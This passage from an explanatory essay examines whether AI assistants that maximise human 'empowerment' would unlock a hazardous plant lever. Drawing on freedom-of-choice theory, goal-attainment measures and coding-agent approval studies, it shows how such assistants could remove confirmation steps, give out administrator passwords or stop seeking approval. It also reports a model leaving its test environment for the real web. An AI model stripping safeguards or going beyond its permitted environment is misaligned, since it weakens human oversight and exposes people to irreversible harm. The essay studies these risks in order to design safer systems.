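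They made the block grid harder by using up to ten blocks instead of two. With two blocks, the new method and Du and colleagues' method ended at about the same level. With more blocks, Du and colleagues' method did worse than an assistant that acted at random, and the new method did much better than both.

The other test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained by imitation played the human cook, and the assistant moved ingredients and dishes. In a cramped kitchen, the new method scored 91.33, compared with 69.26 for random actions, 39.24 for an assistant that inferred the cook's reward, and 5.13 for the older method. The new method also came first in the two other kitchens, by smaller margins. In one of them, the assistant using the new method waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second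 pot was nearly full. An assistant working only to finish a dish would probably have filled the second pot.

Neither task had a dangerous control, and all the people were simulated. The worst results were a blocked path and an unserved dish. The paper's discussion of safety risks covers people who want something that narrows their options, and whose empowerment an assistant should raise.

The paper also offers a mathematical reason to trust the objective. For a long enough horizon,

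$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

where 𝓔 is effective empowerment, 𝓙 is the person's average reward over all the goals they might have, *β* measures how consistently they choose better actions, and *e* is Euler's number. Raising a person's empowerment therefore raises the minimum for how well they do on average. Two assumptions keep this guarantee from covering the lever. The first spreads the person's possible goals evenly over all states, so a destroyed plant is as likely to be what the operator wants as any ventilation speed. The second is that the person can eventually reach every state, which the proof uses to argue that the distant future does not depend on the present one. An operator whose plant is already destroyed can't reach any of the eight settings.

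### Completing a programmer's code

Ellis and colleagues moved from games to a task that people already do with an AI assistant. Their method never calculates how many options a programmer has. It takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point, and has a language model judge how predictable the next stretch of text is. The assistant then trains on the longest continuation that satisfies

$$-\log\hat\pi(\text{continuation}\mid\text{text so far})<\eta$$

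where *π̂* is the probability the model gives the continuation and *η* is a threshold. The reasoning is that a person who types something predictable is exerting little influence over the result.

With *η* set to 0.32, the assistant learned to write text that the model gave a probability of at least about 80 per cent. The researchers trained it on 4,138 programming questions with solutions written by Google's language model Gemma, then had Gemma play the programmer on 554 new problems. Gemma solved 17.6 per cent of them with help from a small Llama model from Meta trained this way, compared with 7.0 per cent when the assistant was trained by the best of the other methods and 6.4 per cent when it was untrained.

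Eighteen people then tried the empowerment assistant and an untrained one limited to short suggestions, each working on one of two short Python problems. They worked without help for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each assistant, in random order. For this study the researchers raised *η* to 4, which allows continuations with a probability as low as 1 in 16, because people in a pilot had preferred it. Fourteen said they would rather use the empowerment assistant. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the untrained assistant's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted. It also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and so interrupted them less.

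This assistant could only propose text, which the programmer had to accept before it entered the program. The acceptance step works like the lever's confirmation step, but the designers fixed it in place, so the assistant could not remove it. Accepting text was a small permanent choice within the simulation, because Gemma could not change code it had already accepted, but a mistake led only to a failed test.

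Ellis and colleagues expect the approach to extend to assistants that act. Such an assistant would take an action itself when it can infer that the person would predictably take it. This would remove the acceptance step for predictable actions, including irreversible ones, and an operator who approves every request without reading it is very predictable.

### What a working password is worth

None of these assistants handled credentials, but there is evidence of how credentials affect the score. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured the effective empowerment of language models that act on their own, such as by browsing websites. Their estimator first converts text into numbers so that two descriptions of the same situation count as one state. It then compares predictions with and without the agent's action, much as the kitchen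 assistant's did. In simple games where they could calculate the true values, the estimates followed them closely.

They then changed a simulated online shop so that the agent started logged out of the administration panel and had to find the username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, logged in on 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. It got no reward for logging in. Typing valid credentials scored an average of 0.268 bits, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. True empowerment cannot be negative, so the minus sign comes from error in the estimate. Most of the reliable difference came from the password, probably because a username alone does not give access.

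The score rises when an agent gains administrator access. Song and colleagues suggest using this to monitor agents, since a sudden rise could be a sign that an agent has acquired privileges nobody listed in advance. But an assistant that maximises a person's score would have a reason to give that person the administrator password, because doing so would raise the score.

The result does not directly test the lever. It concerns the agent's own power, and nobody trained an agent to increase it. It compares passwords that work with passwords that fail, so it does not show whether access to something dangerous scores differently from access to something harmless. Effective empowerment also depends on behaviour, so the score reflects what this agent went on to do in the panel.

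Song and colleagues also found that, in tasks on a copy of the discussion site Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment on 43 of 106 runs, mostly for the real site. It did badly at the tasks, yet its estimated empowerment was about as high as that of two OpenAI models. The researchers attribute this to the variety of outside pages it visited. The estimate therefore counted access to pages beyond a safeguard, the boundary of the test environment, as additional influence.

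The version of their paper published in 2026 leaves the next step, training language-model agents on this kind of score, to future work.

### A test with a lever in it

None of these four studies gave an assistant the choice of unlocking a hazardous control for a person. If an assistant uses exact capacity, the calculation already determines whether it would unlock the control. Trained assistants are harder to predict because they learn to estimate empowerment from limited experience, and some of those estimates depend on what the person does.

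The simplest test would simulate the control room. In each run, a simulated operator tries to reach one of the eight settings and, if the lever is unlocked, accidentally pulls it at a fixed rate. The assistant can leave the panel alone, unlock the lever, or connect a ninth ventilation speed. Its only reward is the empowerment estimate. The experimenters record how often the assistant unlocks the lever and how often the operator destroys the plant.

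Researchers would need to repeat the training at several slip rates. At a slip rate of zero, the operator never touches the lever, so effective empowerment is the same whether or not the lever is locked, and a harmless result would be weak evidence of safety. At one slip in a hundred, the assistant would see plants destroyed during training, and its choices would show whether losing the later settings outweighs gaining an outcome.

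Two variations would help to explain the result. In the first, the lever rings a bell and leaves the settings working, which isolates the effect of permanence. In the second, the designers add a penalty for destroying the plant, which shows how much of any caution comes from the penalty and how much from empowerment. The designers could run the same experiment in the block grid with very little new code by turning one cell into a pit that the person cannot leave and placing a block in front of it.

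## Which options should count as power

An assistant that maximises empowerment counts an unlocked lever as extra power for the operator because the lever produces a ninth outcome. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether options like that add to the freedom offered by a menu, the set of options from which a person can choose. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, distinguishes two reasons to value this freedom. It has instrumental value when a larger menu lets someone get something better, and intrinsic value if having the choice is good in itself. The lever has little instrumental value for an operator, who on almost any day would prefer one of the eight ventilation speeds.

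### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, tried to rank menus by freedom alone, with no information about what anyone prefers. They proposed three axioms:

- **Indifference between no-choice situations:** all menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because there is nothing to choose.
- **Strict monotonicity:** a menu of two different options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
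- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Only one ranking satisfies all three. A menu *A* offers at least as much freedom as a menu *B* exactly when it has at least as many options:

$$A\succeq B\iff |A|\ge |B|$$

The control room shows why. By the first axiom, a panel with only speed 1 ties with a panel that has only the lever. By independence, adding speeds 2 to 8 to both preserves the tie, so an operator who swaps one ventilation speed for the lever loses no freedom. Strict monotonicity ranks a panel with speed 1 and the lever above a panel with speed 1 alone. Adding speeds 2 to 8 to both preserves that ranking, so the unlocked panel offers more freedom than the locked one.

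Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the counting rule "naive". When chance plays no part, empowerment ranks menus in the same order as the counting rule, so a designer who uses empowerment also accepts the theorem's axioms. Anyone who thinks the lever adds nothing has to reject at least one of them.

Sen later rejected strict monotonicity, arguing that someone free to spend the morning as they like gains no freedom worth having from the added option of being beheaded at dawn. He also objected to ranking all single-option menus equally, since being made to do something dreadful differs from being made to do what one would have chosen anyway. A defender of counting can answer that the person made to do something dreadful is worse off but has no less choice, and that the rule only measures choice. This answer preserves the theorem, but it gives an assistant very little reason to maximise the count.

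### Using what people might want

In *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing*, Foster sorts ways of valuing a menu of options by how much they assume about preferences. If no preferences are known, the menu is valued by counting its options. If one preference is known, the menu is worth as much as its best option. If several preferences are possible, the menu can be judged by how well it serves each of them.

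*Freedom counts*, an empirical study of how people rank menus, describes the best-option rule as standard practice in economics. Under this rule, an extra option has value only if the person would choose it over the rest. For an operator who prefers speed 3, the lever then adds nothing, but neither do the other seven speeds. The rule also requires the assistant to know that the operator prefers speed 3, and human-empowerment objectives were meant to avoid needing that kind of knowledge.

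Jones and Sugden proposed an intermediate rule in *Evaluating Choice* (1982), under which an option counts if a reasonable person might choose it. Pattanaik and Xu, who proved the counting theorem, made this rule exact in *On Preference and Freedom* (1998). They count the options on the menu that come first in at least one preference ordering a reasonable person could have. If reasonable operators can differ about the speeds but none of them ranks destruction first, the count is eight whether or not the lever is locked.

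This is much closer to what most people would say about the lever, but it has awkward consequences. Somebody presumably installed the lever for an emergency in which losing the plant is the least bad outcome, such as a fire about to reach a fuel store next door. A reasonable operator might pull it then, so the lever counts as an option in such emergencies but not at other times, and the assistant has to be able to tell the difference. The count can also fall when the available options improve. Suppose the assistant could add an automatic setting that every reasonable operator would prefer to all eight speeds. That setting would then be everyone's first choice, so the count would drop from eight to one, and an assistant that maximised the count would leave the setting out.

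Someone also has to decide who is reasonable. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson, 2020) uses the term "rational". One of its conditions is that a menu offers freedom with some intrinsic value if rational people may differ about which option they most prefer. Another covers adding an option that any rational person must prefer less than everything already on the menu. Rational people may differ about which of the eight speeds they most prefer, but on an ordinary day they must all rank the lever last.

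Using the person's own preferences would avoid the need to define "reasonable". Costella, in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, describes the standard worry that people adapt their preferences to what they can get. For example, an operator who has spent years at a restricted panel may have stopped wanting anything else. Costella argues that rankings based on a person's actual preferences, all things considered, can still be defended. But an assistant that does not learn what its user wants cannot use these rankings, so its designers have to say which preferences are reasonable.

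### Changing tastes and temptation

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, explains why someone might want a larger menu even if only the final choice matters to them. The person picks a menu today and an option from it later, and does not yet know what they will want. A common way to write the value of a menu is

$$V(A)=\sum_t p_t\,\max_{x\in A}u_t(x)$$

where *t* runs over the tastes or circumstances the person may have later, *p_t* is the probability of each, and *u_t(x)* is how good option *x* would be in it. An option that nobody could ever want adds exactly zero, so this formula deals with the beheading. The lever adds a little. If one shift in 10,000 brings an emergency, and pulling the lever would then be worth 500 units more than any ventilation speed, unlocking it adds 0.05 units per shift.

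Taking the maximum in Kreps's formula means assuming that the person always takes the option that is best for them at the time, so a larger menu can never be worse. The formula therefore leaves out accidents. If the operator pulls the lever by accident on one shift in 10,000, and each accident loses 2,000 units, the expected loss is 0.2 units per shift, four times the gain.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, do allow a larger menu to be worse. They give each option two values, *u* for how good the person judges it to be and *v* for how tempting it is, and value a menu as

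$$U(A)=\max_{x\in A}\,[u(x)+v(x)]-\max_{y\in A}v(y)$$

Suppose the operator's preferred fan speed has a *u* of 10, the other speeds have a lower *u*, and every speed has a *v* of 0. The lever has a *u* of −1,000 and a *v* of 4, perhaps because pulling it would end a miserable shift. With the lever locked, the menu is worth 10. With it unlocked, the operator still chooses the preferred speed, but resisting the lever takes effort, which reduces the menu's value to 6. If the lever's *v* were 2,000, the operator would pull it and the menu would be worth −1,000.

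An assistant that used this formula would have a reason to leave the lever locked for an operator who is tempted to pull it. The formula suits a trading account or a tool for deleting records, which people misuse in a bad mood. It suits the plant less well, because an operator with no wish to pull the lever has a *v* of zero for it. The formula then counts no loss from unlocking the lever, even if the operator accidentally catches the handle with a sleeve every week.

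### From options to goals reached

*Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) retells the philosopher's example of two people who have the same options but differ in what they manage to do. Regina reliably does what she says she will do, while Willy is almost always carried away by his urges. Classical measures of freedom depend only on the number and quality of people's options, so by those measures the two are equally free. It would be odd for an assistant to treat them alike when it decides whether to unlock the lever.

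Goal-attainment power does distinguish them, because it depends on how well a person would achieve a goal if they had it. Heitzig and Potham developed the measure in two papers. The earlier one, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), describes it as the effective number of goals a person can achieve.

A goal is a set of states of the world, and the person attains it when the world enters any state in the set. In the 2026 version, the person's capability to reach goal *g* from state *s* is

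$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s\in g\\ 0 & \text{if the process has ended outside } g\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *s′* is the next state and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes a delayed goal count for less. This is the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. With *γ* at 0.99, a goal that is certain to be reached in two steps scores 0.98. The average over next states depends on the human model, so Willy would score lower than Regina on any goal that takes self-control.

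The measure then combines all the goals into one number of bits:

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Heitzig and Potham derive this from axioms in their 2026 paper. Under neutrality, the score can depend on how many goals the person can reach, and how reliably, but not on which goals they are. The score must also rise whenever any goal becomes easier to reach. Goals the person cannot reach must not affect it, and goals that are equally reachable in two situations must not affect how those situations compare. Together these conditions imply that the score is built from a sum with one term per goal. Each term is a power of *C* because the ranking of situations must stay the same if a common delay makes every goal harder to reach by the same factor. The score uses a logarithm because power over two unrelated parts of the world must add up.

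Setting the exponent *ζ* above 1 favours reliable outcomes. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses with four different results in all. The first person has two goals with *C* = 1, so the sum is 2. The second has four goals with *C* = ½, so the sum is 4 × (½)^*ζ*. If *ζ* is 1, the sums are equal. If *ζ* is 2, the second sum is only 1, so the first person has 1 bit of power and the second has none.

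Heitzig and Potham suggest *ζ* = 2, mainly because of a symmetry. Someone who can bring about any of *k* outcomes with certainty has log₂ *k* bits of power. If chance alone picks among the same outcomes, one could say that nature has all the power and the person has none, and with *ζ* = 2 the formula gives −log₂ *k*. The argument is partly aesthetic, and they leave the effects of *ζ* for further study.

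When a person can reach each of *k* goals with certainty, their power is log₂ *k* bits, whatever *ζ* is. This is Pattanaik and Xu's count, with goals in place of options. Neutrality makes a goal that nobody holds count as much as one that everybody holds, just as indifference between single-option menus made all options count equally in their measure. The measure based on goals improves on empowerment where controls serve no goal, as with a board of useless switches. But if each of the nine plant states is a goal and the operator makes no mistakes, unlocking the lever raises the score from 3 bits to 3.17, as before.

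### How many options to offer

Mistakes change the result, because every extra option is one more thing to press by accident. Both papers work out how long a menu the assistant would offer an error-prone person. They use a common human model in which the person chooses each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to *β* times the value of its outcome. The wanted outcome has a value of 1 and every other outcome has a value of 0. A larger *β* means fewer mistakes. With *k* options that lead to *k* different goals, the person gets what they want with probability

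$$C=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}$$

so their power is log₂(*k C^ζ*). Adding options raises *k* but lowers *C*. The score is highest at about

$$k^*=\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

An assistant that maximises empowerment without allowing for slips would keep adding options for as long as it could. Heitzig and Potham's assistant stops at *k** options, which they say avoids overwhelming the person with choices.

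The menu can still be rather long. With *ζ* = 2, the assistant keeps adding options for a fairly accurate person until about half of their choices go wrong. If *β* = 3, for example, the best length is 19, and the person gets the option they want only 53 per cent of the time. With *ζ* = 5, the best menu for the same person has five options, and they get what they want 83 per cent of the time.

The operator's panel has eight speeds, well below 19, so an assistant with *ζ* = 2 and the same human model would unlock the lever. Unlocking it raises the operator's power from 2.14 bits to 2.20, but an operator who wants one of the speeds would then destroy the plant about once in 28 presses. The model makes this mistake as likely as any other because, for a person who wants speed 3, it assigns zero value to both speed 4 and a ruined plant.

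With *ζ* = 5, the same assistant would prefer to cut the panel to five options but would have no preference about which five, because neutrality gives five speeds the same score as four speeds and the lever. The menu-size result therefore limits the number of options without excluding the lever.

### Disaster on the list of goals

The lever therefore counts as power because of what is on the list of possible goals. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham say they want to relate power to any conditions a person might desire. The 2026 paper turns this into a coverage condition, under which every state of the world must belong to at least one goal. A destroyed plant is a state of the world, so at least one goal must include it. They accept this consequence, and both papers describe giving someone the means to harm themselves as a temporary increase in that person's power, which the assistant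 should weigh against the power the person may lose later.

The 2025 paper describes only one assistant trained with this measure, a simulated robot that shared a small grid with a person who could not get past a locked door. Every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. As intended, it did this without knowing which cell the person wanted to reach. Nothing in the grid was dangerous, but a hazardous cell behind the door would also have counted as a possible goal.

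Designers can change the list in several ways, and small changes make a large difference. The table shows the operator's score for a single press, with *ζ* = 2 and no discount for delay. In the last column, an operator who wants one of the speeds accidentally pulls the lever once in 100 presses.

| List of goals | Locked | Unlocked, no slips | Unlocked, slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine states | 3.000 | 3.170 | 3.144 |
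| Destruction given one tenth of the weight of a speed | 3.000 | 3.018 | 2.989 |
| Destruction left out | 3.000 | 3.000 | 2.971 |
| Every combination of states | 8.994 | 8.997 | 8.983 |

With nine equal goals, the assistant would prefer to leave the lever locked only if slips happened more than about once in 15 presses. Under empowerment, the threshold was stricter, about once in 35. Both thresholds come from scores for a single moment. Heitzig and Potham's full objective also adds up the operator's power at later moments, when a destroyed plant would score far lower.

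The last row keeps the list neutral but allows broader goals, such as "speed 3 or 4" or "anything except destruction". The operator can reach 510 of the 511 goals with the lever locked. Unlocking it adds only the goal of destroying the plant, and slips make 255 other goals less reliable. An assistant with this list would leave the lever locked if slips happened more than about once in 510 presses. This is the most promising result for a neutral list, but it has little to do with danger, because a harmless ninth speed that the operator pressed by accident just as often would get the same scores.

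### Neutrality or weights

Heitzig and Potham chose neutrality because they distrust goal inference. They would rather get a general list of human goals from a language model, which requires only statistical data about people, not a model of any individual. Their working hypothesis is that an assistant can be safe and useful without any information about its user's actual goals.

Fairness is another argument for weighting all goals equally, because whoever sets the weights decides whose projects get help. A demolition engineer wants the building to come down, and an archivist may have a legal duty to delete records permanently. If designers give these outcomes a low weight because most people don't want them, the assistant will be least helpful to people with unusual jobs or unpopular aims. Someone who distrusts the designers may prefer an assistant that treats all goals alike, even if it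 is somewhat less safe.

A list can give every entry the same weight and still heavily favour some outcomes. In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham note that some goals may appear in many more variations than others, or be much broader. If the control-room list has eight ventilation speeds and 56 kinds of wreckage, seven eighths of its entries are disasters. Their alternative is to drop the separate list and make each state in the assistant's world model a goal. This removes the choice of list, but someone still decides how finely the world model divides up wreckage. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot that maximises this kind of score can game the choice of goals, which they discuss in a separate manuscript. An assistant with any influence over its list could fill it with things the person can already do.

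To use weights, designers multiply each term in the sum by a number *w_g*:

$$I_w(s)=\log_2\sum_g w_g\,C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

If each speed has a weight of 1 and the operator slips once in 100 presses, the assistant leaves the lever locked as long as destruction has a weight below about 0.16. If the operator slips once in 1,000 presses, the threshold falls to 0.016. To apply these thresholds, the assistant needs a rough judgement that people want to destroy the plant far less often than they want to ventilate it, but it does not need to know which speed the operator wants.

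Heitzig and Potham consider a version of this in their conclusion. The assistant would start with no beliefs about the person's goals, update them by watching the person, and weight options according to those beliefs. By adjusting how fast it learns and forgets, designers could place it anywhere between a pure empowerment assistant and an ordinary one that pursues an inferred goal. But learned weights bring back the errors of goal inference. An assistant that saw someone delete a folder by accident might conclude that they wanted it gone, and make deletion easier.

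Fixed, coarse weights seem better for controls like the lever. Designers already make a value judgement when they decide which states to distinguish, and giving catastrophe a low weight is a smaller step than working out what an individual wants. Equal weights are still reasonable for the ventilation speeds, where a mistaken ranking would do little harm and the operator knows best. The demolition engineer needs a different list of weights, which somebody would have to approve.

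Even a weight of zero has a limited effect. It removes the reward for unlocking the lever, but the only remaining deduction from the score is for the reliability lost when the operator slips, which is 0.03 bits at one slip in 100 presses. If the same key unlocked the lever and a ninth ventilation speed, the assistant would turn it, because the score would rise from 3 bits to 3.14. A negative weight would give the assistant a stronger reason to leave the key alone, but it would break the axiom that a person's power rises with every goal they become better able to reach. It would also mean the designers had decided that some abilities are bad for the operator to have.

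## Guards, delays and confirmation steps

The lock on the control-room lever removes one outcome, but an operator who wants to destroy the plant can still do so with the cover and the confirmation step in place, by lifting the cover and approving the pull. Both take time, though, and a measure calculated over a fixed number of steps can give the operator a lower score when each action requires more steps.

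### What a confirmation step costs

Suppose a machine accepts four commands, and at each step a person can give one of them or do nothing. An assistant scores the person's empowerment by counting the possible command histories, which are records of which commands the machine executed and when. Each step has five possibilities, so four steps allow 5⁴ = 625 histories, or 9.29 bits.

The designers then require the person to confirm each command in the following step. Let *a(n)* be the number of histories that fit into *n* steps. If nothing happens in the first step, the person has *n* − 1 steps left. If the person gives one of the four commands and confirms it, that uses two steps and leaves *n* − 2. Therefore

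$$a(n)=a(n-1)+4\,a(n-2),\qquad a(0)=a(1)=1$$

A single step allows only one history, because the person has no time to confirm anything. The rule gives 5 histories for two steps, 9 for three and 29 for four. A command that the person gives but never confirms leaves the same record as doing nothing, so it adds no history. The score for four steps is log₂ 29, or 4.86 bits. An assistant that removed the confirmation step would gain 4.43 bits, compared with only 0.17 bits for unlocking the lever in the control room.

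Other safeguards on the same machine cost less:

| Safeguard | Histories in four steps | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 625 | 9.29 |
| Confirmation for one of the four commands | 305 | 8.25 |
| Lock on one of the four commands | 256 | 8.00 |
| Every command takes effect one step late | 125 | 6.97 |
| Confirmation for every command | 29 | 4.86 |

The delay lowers the count less than confirming every command does, because the person can keep giving commands while an earlier one is pending. Only the command given at the last step takes effect too late to count. If only one of the four commands is dangerous, designers can require confirmation for that one alone and lose about 1 bit, but an assistant that maximises the count would still remove the confirmation step.

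These figures count only executed commands. If the designers also count what appears on the display, a pending command is itself an outcome, and cancelling it differs from confirming it. A dialogue screen with confirm and cancel buttons raises the total for the fully guarded machine from 29 histories to 157, or 7.29 bits. Suppose instead that pressing the same command again confirms it, pressing another command replaces it, and waiting cancels it. All five choices then lead to different displays at every step, so the total returns to 625. The machine still executes nothing without a second press, but the confirmation step no longer lowers the total.

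A longer horizon widens the gap. Over ten steps the person has 9,765,625 possible histories without confirmation and 7,589 with it, a difference of 10.33 bits. Each further step adds 2.32 bits to the score without confirmation and about 1.36 bits to the score with it.

The loss of empowerment can also disappear completely. Klyubin and colleagues' original measure counts final states, so a state that takes two steps to reach counts fully at any horizon of two steps or more. If the operator has to confirm whichever of the eight ventilation settings they choose, empowerment is zero over one step, because the setting can't change that quickly, and 3 bits over two. A designer who doesn't want the assistant to remove confirmation steps could count final states and choose a horizon long enough for the person to finish confirming. This removes the assistant's reward for dropping the step but doesn't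 give it a reason to keep the step.

### Slips happen before the channel begins

A confirmation step is useful because people make mistakes, but channel capacity leaves out the mistakes that such a step usually catches. These are slips between what an operator intends and what they press, and the channel begins at the press. If an operator means to select speed 3 but hits the lever that destroys the plant, the formula treats this as perfect transmission because the lever worked reliably. A confirmation step that prevents the accident therefore adds nothing to the score.

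Effective empowerment, which uses the person's actual behaviour, can reward slips. In the earlier example of the box with two buttons and two lamps, suppose a person always wants the green lamp but presses the wrong button one time in ten. The presses vary and the lamps follow them, so the mutual information between presses and lamps is 0.47 bits. If a confirmation step caught every slip, the person would light only the green lamp, and the score would fall to zero even though they always got what they wanted.

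A confirmation step can, however, raise empowerment when the mistake happens after the press. When the wiring lit the wrong lamp one time in ten, empowerment fell from 1 bit to 0.53. If the box shows which lamp it is about to light and lets the person cancel once and press again, the wrong lamp comes on only when the wiring fails twice, or one time in a hundred. Empowerment then rises to 0.92 bits, so an assistant that maximises it would have a reason to install this check.

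The check has value only if designers define empowerment so that the person can choose a rule for responding to the display, such as "cancel if the display shows red". In Klyubin and colleagues' version, the person fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, so they could not cancel in response to the display.

The channel could also start at the operator's intention, so that slips count as noise. The earlier figure of 3.10 bits, for an operator who sometimes catches the lever by accident, was calculated this way. The assistant then needs a human model, in this case an estimate of how often each intention leads to the wrong press. Goal-attainment power, which measures how reliably a person could reach each possible goal, already includes a human model.

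### When the assistant asks for confirmation

Heitzig and Potham (2026) work out how often an assistant that maximises this measure would ask. A person wants it to do one of two things, A or B. Before the person says anything, the assistant commits to a number *k*, and it will act once the person has given an order and confirmed it *k* − 1 times. Each answer takes one step and has the same probability *ε* of being a slip. The assistant does what the person wanted if all *k* answers are correct, and does the other thing if all *k* are slips. If the answers are mixed, the person has to start again.

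The person's capability to get the right action is then

$$C=\frac{\gamma^k(1-\varepsilon)^k}{1-\gamma^k\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^k-\varepsilon^k\right]}$$

where *γ* is the discount for each step of delay. The numerator is the chance of success in the first round, reduced for the *k* steps it takes. The part in square brackets is the chance of having to start again, and the division adds up the successes in all the later rounds.

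The table below compares the first three choices of *k* for a slip rate of 10 per cent and a discount of 0.99. The last column gives the person's power over the two goals when the exponent *ζ* is 2.

| Orders needed (*k*) | Chance of ending with the right action | Capability *C* | Power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.964 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.958 | 0.88 |

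The assistant chooses to require two orders, so it asks once before obeying. A second question would remove most of the remaining errors, but there are few left, and the extra delay would outweigh that benefit. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham had the assistant ask twice with the same slip rate and discount, but the formula gives one question, which matches the later paper.

As the slip rate rises, the assistant first asks more questions and then fewer. With the same discount, it obeys at once if fewer than about one answer in 95 is a slip. At a slip rate of 20 per cent it asks twice. At 49 per cent it again obeys at once, because someone who answers almost at random would rarely confirm a correct order.

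Heitzig and Potham contrast this with an assistant that maximises channel capacity, which they say would "see no reason to ask for confirmation". If its capacity measure discounted later outcomes, as in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, they say it would obey right away. They do not prove this separately, but it follows from where the channel begins. Both A and B remain possible whatever *k* is, so capacity without a discount is 1 bit with or without the question. With a discount, every question lowers the score because it causes a delay. The claim would fail if the channel started at the intention.

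The proposition does not distinguish dangerous controls from harmless ones, because A and B are interchangeable. If A is speed 3 and B is the destruction of the plant, the assistant asks the same number of questions about each. An operator who slips once in 100 presses is just below the threshold of one in 95, so the assistant would carry out an accidental order to destroy the plant without asking. Heitzig and Potham mention another reason to ask before an irreversible action, which is that the person keeps the power to decide for longer. The proposition leaves this out because it assumes an assistant whose objective counts only the person's current power.

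### Slips and deliberate acts

A confirmation step requires the same person to confirm the action, so it stops someone who made a mistake but not someone who meant it. A cover over the handle works similarly. A lock that the operator can't open stops both, as does a second key held by a colleague who refuses to turn it.

An assistant that maximizes the operator's goal-attainment power has a reason to keep only the safeguards that catch slips. With nine equal goals and one slip in 100 presses, unlocking the lever raises the operator's power from 3 bits to 3.144. Adding a confirmation step that catches every slip raises it to 3.170, if the extra delay is negligible. The assistant would therefore unlock the lever and keep the confirmation step.

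A confirmation step that catches slips also removes the assistant's reason to leave the lever locked. Without that step, the assistant left it locked when designers gave destruction a low enough weight among the goals, but only because slips made the other goals harder to achieve reliably. With the step, any weight above zero is enough to make the assistant unlock the lever. Designers who want both safeguards have to protect the lock another way, such as with a rule that the assistant may not touch it.

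A waiting period with a cancel button gives the operator time to notice a slip, and gives someone who acted in anger time to reconsider. Only the first benefit counts towards goal-attainment power, because an operator who destroys the plant on purpose and regrets it an hour later has still reached a goal. The wait itself counts as a loss, since at a discount factor of 0.99 a ten-step delay lowers the capability by nearly 10 per cent. An assistant maximising this power would therefore shorten a cooling-off period to the length that catching slips alone could justify.

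Some people would accept letting a deliberate command through, for the sake of autonomy, when the control harms only its user. This is harder to accept for passwords and payment permissions, because the command may come from a thief, and a confirmation step gives no protection if it appears on the thief's own screen.

### How often people read the prompt

Heitzig and Potham's formula assumes that each answer is independent, with the same chance of a slip however many questions came before. Recent evidence from coding agents suggests that this is too optimistic. Coding agents are programs built on language models that run commands and change files on a developer's computer, and many ask permission first. Nobody trained these agents to maximise empowerment, so the evidence concerns how much confirmation steps help, not how an assistant with that objective would behave.

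Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they do refuse when a request gives them something to think about. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had reduced the number of requests they see, either by clicking "don't ask again" for a type of command or by using a mode that skips permission checks.

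Anthropic also ran a controlled test. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They rejected the command 13.6 per cent of the time. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

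These figures may be unreliable, because the testers worked in an artificial environment rather than on their own projects and so had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic check. The decline over a session is easier to trust than the exact rates, because the early and late prompts came from the same setting.

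It also fits an older finding, cited by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, that people pay less attention to warnings as the warnings repeat. Their survey of 203 developers who use coding agents found that 64 per cent often approve at least one type of action without looking at it closely. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, the figure was 61 per cent, not significantly different from the rest. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70 per cent, compared with 43 per cent of the others). Those who worked on safety-critical systems also did so more often for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from volunteers. The most experienced users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference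 between developers who knew of a problem and those who did not remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show line-by-line changes to the code, less often approved destructive commands or access to secrets. A confirmation prompt may work better when it gives the person something specific to check.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. An assistant that learned its model of the user from approval records and took them at face value would wrongly infer that the user almost never makes mistakes, and would stop asking for approval.

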